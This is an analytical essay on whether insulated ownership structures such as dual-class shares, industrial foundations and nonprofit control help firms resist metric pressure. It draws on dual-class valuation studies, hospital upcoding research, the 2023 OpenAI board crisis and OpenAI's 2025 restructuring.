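*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) examined how companies with dual-class shares fare as they age. The study matched 563 companies with dual-class shares to 563 without them, drawn from 8,277 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2019. The companies in each pair were in the same industry, listed within two years of each other, and had similar assets and profitability before listing.

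The study measured each company's value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets. At the end of the year they listed, dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20 and the others 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium disappeared after about five years. From roughly the seventh year, dual-class companies were worth less than similar companies with equal votes, and the discount settled at about 0.2 points of Q. In two further checks, the discount appeared only after nine years.

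Cremers and colleagues suggest that extra votes are most useful while a founder still has an unusual plan that outside investors might interrupt. The early premium was larger in companies that a founder still helped manage, especially when that founder was younger. As the company matures, the plan succeeds or fails, and the founder's talents matter less. Insiders also sell shares but keep most of the votes, so they bear less of the cost of a bad decision. Companies where this gap between votes and ownership widened after listing lost more of their value.

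The entrenchment objection to insulated ownership is that a structure that stops investors from removing a good leader also stops them from removing a bad one. Among companies that listed with a founder in management, the founder still had a leading role eight years later in 88% of the dual-class companies and 76% of the others. Only about a fifth of dual-class companies gave up their unequal voting rights within ten years. A founder who did so would lose control and receive only part of any rise in the share price, so relying on founders to do it voluntarily is a weak safeguard. Cremers and colleagues favor letting the other shareholders vote on the arrangement after seven years.

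Selection might explain the early premium. Investors who badly want a company's shares will accept weaker voting rights, so companies that are already highly valued can impose dual-class shares, and their valuations may later drift back to normal. That would explain why the premium fades but not why there is a lasting discount, which seems to require that entrenchment lowers a company's value.

A discount doesn't necessarily mean that the founder is treating anyone except shareholders badly. If a founder refused to release a profitable chatbot because it flattered its users, the company's Tobin's Q would fall, just as it would if the founder spent the same money on a private jet. The finding that control lasts after the original reason for it has weakened carries over better to AI developers.

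Trustees are an extreme case of votes without ownership. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a rising share price, but they also lose no money if they choose poor directors. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake, so it can gain or lose money. Whether that makes it a better controller depends on whether one worries more about carelessness or about a preference for growth.

### Novo Nordisk in 2025

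Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, is about as well protected from outside shareholders as a listed company can be, because its foundation holds around 77% of the votes and 28% of the shares.

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the United States to Eli Lilly, whose competing drugs Mounjaro and Zepbound produced greater weight loss. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The announcement mentioned market challenges, the falling share price and the foundation's wishes. In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would step down because the foundation wanted a larger and faster change to the board than they did. In November the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as chair of the company.

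An activist investor would have wanted a similar change. Outside shareholders lacked the votes to force it, but the foundation itself responded when the company lost sales to a rival. It had reason to act because its purpose includes keeping the company strong, and its grants to science and charity depend on the company's profits.

Thomsen and colleagues found a hint of the same behavior in their Danish data. After they adjusted for the number of managers and other differences, managers usually left foundation-owned firms less often than other firms. After a year of losses, though, managers left foundation-owned firms slightly more often. The change wasn't statistically significant among companies with at least 100 employees, so it is weak evidence about one as large as Novo Nordisk. Still, it counts against the idea that a foundation will leave managers alone when rivals are winning.

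Novo Nordisk lost to a better drug, and pressure to respond to that is good for patients. Nothing in this episode shows that the foundation pushed the company to mislead patients or sell worse drugs. But the foundation would have felt the same pressure if Lilly had won customers with a product that they liked but that was bad for them. An insulated owner can therefore still fire a chief executive who loses customers by turning down a popular but flattering chatbot.

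### Hospitals that compete with for-profit rivals

American hospitals are a better test of product-market pressure than drug companies. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals treat similar patients, often in the same city, and both receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. For each admission, Medicare pays an amount that depends on the patient's diagnostic category, which the hospital reports and which serves as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. A hospital can therefore earn more by moving patients into higher-paying categories without giving them more care, a practice called upcoding.

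Upcoding is a clear example of metric optimization, but it is hard to prove in a single case because doctors can reasonably disagree about a diagnosis. In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) studied pneumonia and other respiratory infections, which are often difficult to tell apart. They tracked the share of these patients that each kind of hospital put in the most expensive category, respiratory infections, which paid about $2,000 more than pneumonia.

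Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit, by 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and by 37 points at those that converted from nonprofit to for-profit. Patients are unlikely to have become so much sicker at one kind of hospital than at another, so ownership seems to have made a difference. But upcoding also increased at nonprofits, which have no shareholders to demand it.

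Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals were almost as likely to upcode as the for-profits. If so, nonprofit ownership went with more honest billing mainly where most of a hospital's competitors were also nonprofits, and the average gap between the two kinds of owner does not show how widely it varied by place.

However, for-profit hospitals choose their locations and may favor areas where patients are profitable or billing is already lax, and Silverman and Skinner found important regional differences. Nonprofits in those areas might have upcoded more even if no for-profit hospital had arrived.

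Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, partly avoided this problem by studying a change in hospital payments. California introduced a program that gave hospitals a stronger financial reason to treat patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Nonprofit hospitals responded much more in areas with many for-profit hospitals than elsewhere. Because Duggan compared responses to the same new incentive, long-standing differences between areas are less likely to explain the result.

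In this case the payments were useful because they encouraged hospitals to take poor patients. The nonprofits that behaved most like businesses therefore responded best to what the state wanted. Competition made them more sensitive to payment, and whether that helped patients depended on what the payment rewarded.

Duggan's explanation also complicates the argument that an insulated owner resists pressure as long as it has spare money. Duggan found that differences in financial constraints didn't explain the pattern. If nonprofits gave in only because competition had made them poor, the ones short of money should have responded most. Nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals also had different governing boards, which Duggan takes as a sign that competition made the nonprofits more interested in profit. If that is right, extra money alone won't protect a nonprofit's aims. A board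 that watches commercial rivals for years may start judging its own managers by the same results, or choose new members who do.

A 1988 change in Medicare's rules made upcoding more profitable, enough to raise a hospital's operating margin by five percentage points or more. In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006), Dafny and Dranove found that hospitals with more unused room to upcode were more likely to replace their management with a new team of for-profit managers. Holding back on upcoding made a hospital attractive to managers who would upcode more, which agrees with the very large rise in upcoding that Silverman and Skinner found at converted hospitals.

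Insulated ownership can help directly here if it prevents a change of control. A nonprofit hospital whose board can sell it, or hire a for-profit company to run it, is protected only as long as the board refuses. The hospitals in these studies had no shareholders who could force a sale, yet many converted.

*Penn's Mark Pauly Calls on States to Revive Hospital Competition*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses a different loophole, in Medicare's extra payments for unusually expensive patients. For-profit hospitals were again more likely to exploit it. Some nonprofits did too, but they spent the extra revenue differently. The episode also raised spending by private insurers, who probably passed the cost on to employers and their workers.

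The hospital studies generally find that nonprofits game payment rules less on average, though some still do it. Spending the proceeds on something worthwhile doesn't help the people who paid. If a foundation's chatbot kept lonely users talking longer than was good for them, and the foundation spent the revenue on medical research, those users would be no better off than if a hedge fund had owned the chatbot.

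### Applying these results to AI developers

An AI developer needs far more outside capital than most of the companies in these studies. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth, and they would expect trouble if others had to adopt it. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) studied 74,670 projects in the American natural gas industry. Private producers drilled more when cheap projects became attractive, but when a new opportunity needed a lot of capital that they didn't have, they sold it to listed companies.

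Asker and colleagues argue in response to the gas study that share prices in that industry react less to earnings than in most, so listed producers had little reason to think short-term. An AI developer may be worse off than those producers, because it needs capital as badly as one with an expensive field and its investors also watch its latest growth figures closely. DeepSeek relied on its founder's money for three years before it, too, had to look for investors.

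The Danish results are hard to apply to AI developers, which are younger and compete in a faster-moving market. The typical Danish foundation received a company that was already about 30 years old, with a settled business and plenty of equity. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. A conservative balance sheet helps a company survive a recession, but it won't win back users who have switched to a better model. The dual-class results are averages over many years, so they don't show how a founder behaves in the weeks after a rival's launch.

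The hospital studies can compare nonprofits across local markets in the United States, because some markets have many for-profit hospitals and others have few. Researchers can't make the same comparison for the leading AI developers, which compete for largely the same customers, staff and computing capacity around the world. There is no sheltered market in which to observe an insulated developer. All of them are in something like the heavily for-profit areas, where nonprofit hospitals upcoded almost as much as their rivals. This comparison doesn't support a precise forecast, because there are only a handful of developers, each with its own founders and its own kind of insulation, and they can differ from the average hospital in any direction.

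The Danish foundations also have different aims from OpenAI's. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations that put charitable work before their business, as OpenAI's is supposed to do. An owner whose first duty is to keep a company alive will be patient, but may be especially unwilling to let it fall behind for the sake of outsiders.

Survival, investment and market value measure how well a company is doing but provide almost no information about how it treats other people. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a more relevant comparison, covering 28 countries. Foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional companies on environmental, social and governance ratings, while remaining financially competitive. Selection is a problem here too, and the ratings are themselves a proxy metric that companies can optimize.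 The results at least suggest that some foundations care about more than the company's survival.

Upcoding harms outsiders, and researchers can count it because every patient moved to a more expensive category leaves a bill. Nonprofit ownership had only slowed its growth, but outside pressure from bad publicity and federal lawsuits reduced it sharply after 1996. Medicare could check hospitals' bills against their medical records. When a chatbot flatters its users, the evidence is in conversations and A/B test results that the developer has but outsiders usually don't see.

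## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days, although no investor had the votes to overrule the board. A lawsuit later made public many of the participants' messages and much of their sworn testimony, giving outsiders a rare view of how an AI developer's controlling board behaves under pressure.

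### What the board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money for computing, and capped what investors in that company could earn. In its statement announcing Altman's firing, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for all of the company's activities. It added that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

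The cap on investors' returns was loose. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in a 2019 email that it was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it constrained anyone much, according to court records that GeekWire examined. An investor with a cap that high wants growth about as much as one without a cap.

Microsoft was by far the largest investor but had no seat on the board. Its contract required investors who had supplied most of the capital to approve "Major Decisions," such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the capital, so it had an effective veto, which mattered when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The rights GeekWire lists do not cover the choice of chief executive. Microsoft also had an exclusive deal to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a license to use its technology.

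The board had been independent of investors for years, but it had only recently become independent of Altman. It had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which happened only after several directors left in quick succession.

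### From November 17 to November 22

Much of the evidence about the crisis comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises, and Musk's lawyer plans to appeal (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

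No court has settled the conflicts in the testimony. Some witnesses still owned large stakes in OpenAI, and GeekWire examined exhibits that Musk's side had selected to support its case.

At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, Altman would have found a way to make them disappear. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that removed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

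The directors told Murati that evening. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel when Sutskever fired him by video call, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the episode from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The board's public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, quit within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

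By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to testimony by Sutskever, who disagreed with her, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission.

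Sutskever also described a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put them in charge of OpenAI. The idea was abandoned almost immediately. Toner disputes parts of this account. Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she arranged the call or that the other directors supported a merger.

On Sunday, November 19, Murati moved to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The board said it stood by its decision to fire Altman because his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. In text messages between that evening and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether to send the board a letter from employees. She answered that it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits." On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire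 Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday, employees threatened in their letter to the board to move to Microsoft en masse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed, or over 90%. Field puts the number at more than 750, which would be about 97%. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after he had fired Altman.

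By Tuesday the negotiations had turned to who would sit on a new board. Altman texted Microsoft's executives for their views. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the unredacted messages, in which Scott firmly rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Late that night, already November 22 on the East Coast, OpenAI announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, initially without a board seat. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo would stay on the board. The software executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers would join him. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the new board.

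### Investors and customers

Investors couldn't vote the directors out, but press reports at the time said some were considering suing them. They would probably have had a weak case. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, told the jury that nonprofits have no owners and that their directors must be faithful to the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Stokel-Walker writes that investors put huge pressure on the board. But the evidence reported from the trial includes few specific threats apart from Microsoft's actions, so it is hard to tell how much other investors contributed.

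Investors could also withdraw an offer. That autumn, a group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's firing put the sale in doubt. This capital-market pressure reached the board through the employees, since the independent directors had no shares to sell and would have lost no money if the sale collapsed.

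Customers seem to have mattered least. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told employees the following week that OpenAI had not lost a single customer. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because few businesses could switch AI suppliers in under a week and most ChatGPT users had little reason to care who ran the company. Nadella did feel the need to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Pressure from customers might have become much stronger if the crisis had lasted months, or if so many engineers had left that ChatGPT stopped working properly.

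### Microsoft and the staff

Microsoft was OpenAI's main funder and cloud supplier and, from that weekend, an alternative employer for its staff. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. None of the published messages shows Microsoft threatening to withhold money or computing power. It may not have needed to, because the directors knew that Microsoft supplied both.

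The job offer had a clearer effect. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching employees' pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. That is more than $30 million for each of about 770 employees, and almost twice the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Microsoft's license would probably also have let the team continue much of its work.

Microsoft acted partly out of weakness. According to GeekWire's report from the courtroom, Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join competitors. He said that hiring them himself was not his preference. But it made little difference for OpenAI's board whether Microsoft made the offer out of ambition or fear.

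Microsoft's power as a supplier isn't clearly a form of capital-market pressure. Microsoft was an investor, but a cloud company with no stake in OpenAI could have had the same control over OpenAI's computing and made the same job offer. It wasn't product-market pressure either, since Microsoft wasn't threatening to take its business elsewhere. Race pressure explains why OpenAI needed so much computing, but not why it depended on one company for it. Denying investors a vote doesn't reduce this kind of dependence, though a second large supplier would have.

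Microsoft also influenced who would run the nonprofit next. Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He also said that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his advice. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones. Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals surrounded by for-profit rivals had different boards, but at OpenAI the board changed within days, and a commercial partner commented on the candidates.

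The employees' power depended on both the share sale and Microsoft's offer. The sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, and the offer made it much easier to leave if he didn't return. Without the offer, many would have had to choose between working for an unfamiliar chief executive and giving up valuable stock.

That doesn't prove they signed for the money. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity, although his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly to bring Altman back. Other employees may have been loyal to Altman, or reluctant to refuse when nearly all their colleagues had signed. Comparing how quickly employees with large and small shareholdings signed would help separate these motives.

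Employees with stock resemble investors, but they can also take their skills to a rival. On Monday Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers "to Demis or Elon," meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Competition between labs made those researchers valuable to rivals, but their demand was about who should lead OpenAI, not how fast it should move. A lab with no outside investors would also risk losing researchers. DeepSeek was losing them to larger companies before it took any outside money.

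### Did nonprofit control fail?

The board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it, but it had no way to keep the company running afterward. If the directors had refused to give in and the staff had carried out their threat to leave, the board would have been left in charge of a nearly empty organization. The same people would have continued their work inside Microsoft, a listed company with no nonprofit above it. Toner reportedly held that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. That view is easier to defend if destroying the company would have stopped or slowed the work, which Microsoft's offer made unlikely.

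On this reading, nonprofit control failed because the nonprofit controlled the company but not the people and computing power that made it valuable. The other common explanation is that the directors handled the firing badly.

Sutskever called the process of firing Altman "rushed" and said the board was inexperienced in board matters. He had relied heavily on Murati's account, and when a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to several people named in his memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the firing. Nadella, who called the board's conduct "amateur city," testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond its public statement.

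The directors also failed to secure Murati's support. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had helped persuade the board. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realizing that "she was the wind." With Murati's public backing and a few concrete examples of what Altman had done, the directors might have kept enough staff to survive the week.

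However, the distrust of Altman that led the board to fire him also explains some of its poor preparation. Its members worked in secret because Sutskever expected Altman to stop them if he found out, and secrecy made it hard to interview witnesses or warn Microsoft. Any board that relies on its chief executive for information will have trouble building a case against that person. The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for the vague public statement, because Altman already knew about the firing by then.

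The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk replaced the company's chief executive and chair in 2025 and kept control throughout. The foundation had far more experience than OpenAI's directors, but it was trying to win back sales, a goal that investors and employees with shares had good reason to welcome. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, fired a leader whose company had grown enormously. An insulated owner may find it much easier to remove a chief executive for poor financial results than for being untrustworthy or careless.

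The OpenAI case is enough to disprove the claim that a legal right to fire the chief executive guarantees control. But we can't tell from one case how often a board would lose such a fight. We also can't tell which cause was decisive at OpenAI, because a popular leader, a pending share sale, a dominant supplier and a badly explained decision were all present. Nor do we know what would have happened if the board had tried something less drastic, such as delaying a product. Employees might have complained about a delay without threatening to leave.

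### What the dispute was about

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. It concluded that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

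The review had limits. Taylor and Summers, two of the directors Altman had proposed while negotiating his return, oversaw it, and OpenAI never published the full report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor and Summers's independence. The directors who fired Altman agree with the review on the main point. Toner told the court that they had acted on a "pattern of behavior" that raised questions of honesty and candor, according to Lopatto. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

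If the dispute was about trust, it is only indirect evidence of whether insulated ownership helps developers resist pressure to optimize metrics. The board wasn't asking anyone to accept slower growth or a less popular chatbot. But some of the information that directors said they hadn't received, or couldn't rely on, concerned product launches and safety checks.

The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a May 2024 interview, reported in Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024), Toner said that nobody had told the board in advance. She testified at trial that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge.

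Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" based on existing technology. He said the directors had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about this release. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks Toner's claims one by one, notes that Altman appears to accept that the board wasn't told. The disagreement is therefore about whether the launch was important enough to report. Altman's defense is more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, since few people expected a research preview to reach 100 million users within two months.

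Even by Altman's account, the board couldn't have influenced how or when ChatGPT was released. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure was meant to protect against pressure from investors, but could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. If directors learn about a new product from Twitter, they are also unlikely to be told that one version of it flatters users more than another.

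A second example, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo, is less well established. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his opinion assumed that the allegation was true. Sutskever had included a version of the allegation in his memo, but he admitted under questioning that he didn't know whether the model had gone through OpenAI's internal safety board, because he had heard the story from Murati. If true, the allegation would connect the firing to pressure to release products quickly, but this testimony doesn't prove that the allegation is true.

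The trial produced more direct evidence of pressure to meet a metric in the year before the firing. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching it was important for Microsoft's continued investment, at a time when Microsoft was considering investing up to $10 billion more. In a list of complaints she apparently shared with Altman that September, she wrote that his position was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number."

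Microsoft had no vote on the board then either. The target reached employees through the terms of the next funding round despite OpenAI's insulated ownership. OpenAI pursued the target partly by expanding its sales team and its business with corporate customers, which may not have harmed users. Once ChatGPT became popular, Microsoft also took an interest in its numbers. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when paid subscriptions would start, said sooner was best, and two weeks later asked how many people had subscribed.

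## Investors and the nonprofit at OpenAI since 2023

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's investors still had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they could attach conditions to new money, and they used those conditions to change the company's structure. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profits and narrowed the rule that its mission comes before profit, so that the rule now covers only safety and security. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for it.

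### The conditions on new money

In May 2025 OpenAI wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to answer a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asking his office to protect the nonprofit's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares, and that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes."

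If OpenAI didn't restructure, the $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would become debt, and it might already have spent the money. In spring 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank disclosed that it could cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year, which put future computing budgets at risk.

The nonprofit's board could legally have turned down both offers, but OpenAI argued in the letter that it would then have fallen behind. Training GPT-3 in 2020 had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, much of it on AI. OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate its need for money because it was defending its plan, but its rivals' budgets were public.

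Pressure to keep up with other AI developers therefore gave investors their bargaining power. A nonprofit willing to run a smaller lab could have kept the old structure and gone without the investors' money. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, rules out that choice by saying that the organization must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society. The directors could therefore see accepting the investors' terms as part of their charitable duty.

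### What OpenAI proposed and what it got

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with a minority of the shares and no special say over the company.

An American charity has no shareholders to object to such a plan, so state attorneys general act for the public it is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so both states had a role. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's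 letter describes the change as its board's decision, made after talks with both offices and with civic leaders. Both accounts can be true, since the attorneys general could have challenged the plan in court and OpenAI needed to avoid that.

Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff who opposed the conversion, compared the old structure with the proposal and the final deal. The table draws on its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

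| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; can block unsafe releases |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | Only on safety and security |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Cap not mentioned | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus rights to more shares |

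Investors accepted the final deal even though they still couldn't choose directors, and in March 2026 they put in another $122 billion. This suggests that they mainly wanted ordinary shares with no limit on profits, and that OpenAI's first proposal gave up more of the nonprofit's power than its funding required. But the investors' full terms aren't public, so some may have asked for the nonprofit's removal and settled for less.

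The nonprofit's protection in this episode came from two elected attorneys general, who did not need to please OpenAI's investors. Its board had supported the December proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general got much of that control back. A developer controlled by its founders lacks this protection, because attorneys general don't supervise founders on the public's behalf.

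### How the deal changed the nonprofit's own incentives

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that under the old cap, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake went to the nonprofit. A cap that high had done little to curb investors' desire for growth, so removing it probably changed little for them.

The change matters more for the nonprofit. It used to own about 2% of the business and would have become rich only if OpenAI made extraordinary profits. Now it owns ordinary shares, and every rise in their price makes it richer. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. That total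 exceeds the assets of any other American charity.

At that size, a 1% fall in the value of the foundation's equity would cost it $1.4 billion. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A director who cares only about curing diseases could therefore come to see a less engaging chatbot as a loss of money for medical research.

The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the deadline rewards speed and could influence decisions about releasing models. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a 15-year warrant, so the concern applies more to a long pause or a decision to give up a profitable line of business.

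After the restructuring, Microsoft held 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held about 47%. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which should make OpenAI less dependent on a single supplier than it was in 2023. In return, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Transformer. OpenAI must therefore keep earning or raising large sums even if its shareholders become patient.

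### Control over the board

The nonprofit's main powers come with its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, it alone can appoint the company's directors, under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, or create other shares that can vote for directors, with some exceptions for one existing class.

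The nonprofit has "the sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain traced this difference to the company's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote.

If each share carries one vote, shareholders other than the foundation held 74% of the votes after the restructuring. Removing a director whom the foundation supported would take about nine-tenths of those votes. Shareholders would need Microsoft to join them, because the remaining investors and employees held only 47% of all votes. Even then, the foundation would appoint the replacement. Shareholders could punish a director who kept turning down profitable products, but they would have trouble taking over the board.

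A more serious weakness is that the agreement lets the nonprofit's board give away the nonprofit's powers by surrendering its Class N shares. The board must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in the rights of those shares. That gives the office time to investigate and go to court, but no automatic veto. Nonprofit hospitals' boards could give up control in the same way.

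### Is engagement a safety issue?

On most questions, the directors of OpenAI's company have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise," they may consider only the mission, and the agreement explicitly forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

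For a developer under pressure to optimize metrics, much depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a September review that OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets the phrase. Two documents that might settle the matter are also unpublished: the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution on the powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and the contract that gives the SSC a right of approval over the company's safety decisions.

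The public text supports a broad reading in some places. It covers safety issues related to the whole enterprise, including but not limited to the SSC's decisions. The SSC can also demand changes to a model that has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so a danger doesn't have to be on the company's official list to count. OpenAI also promises to keep reducing "risks to teens and others" from its products, which could cover a chatbot that keeps a distressed teenager talking late into the night.

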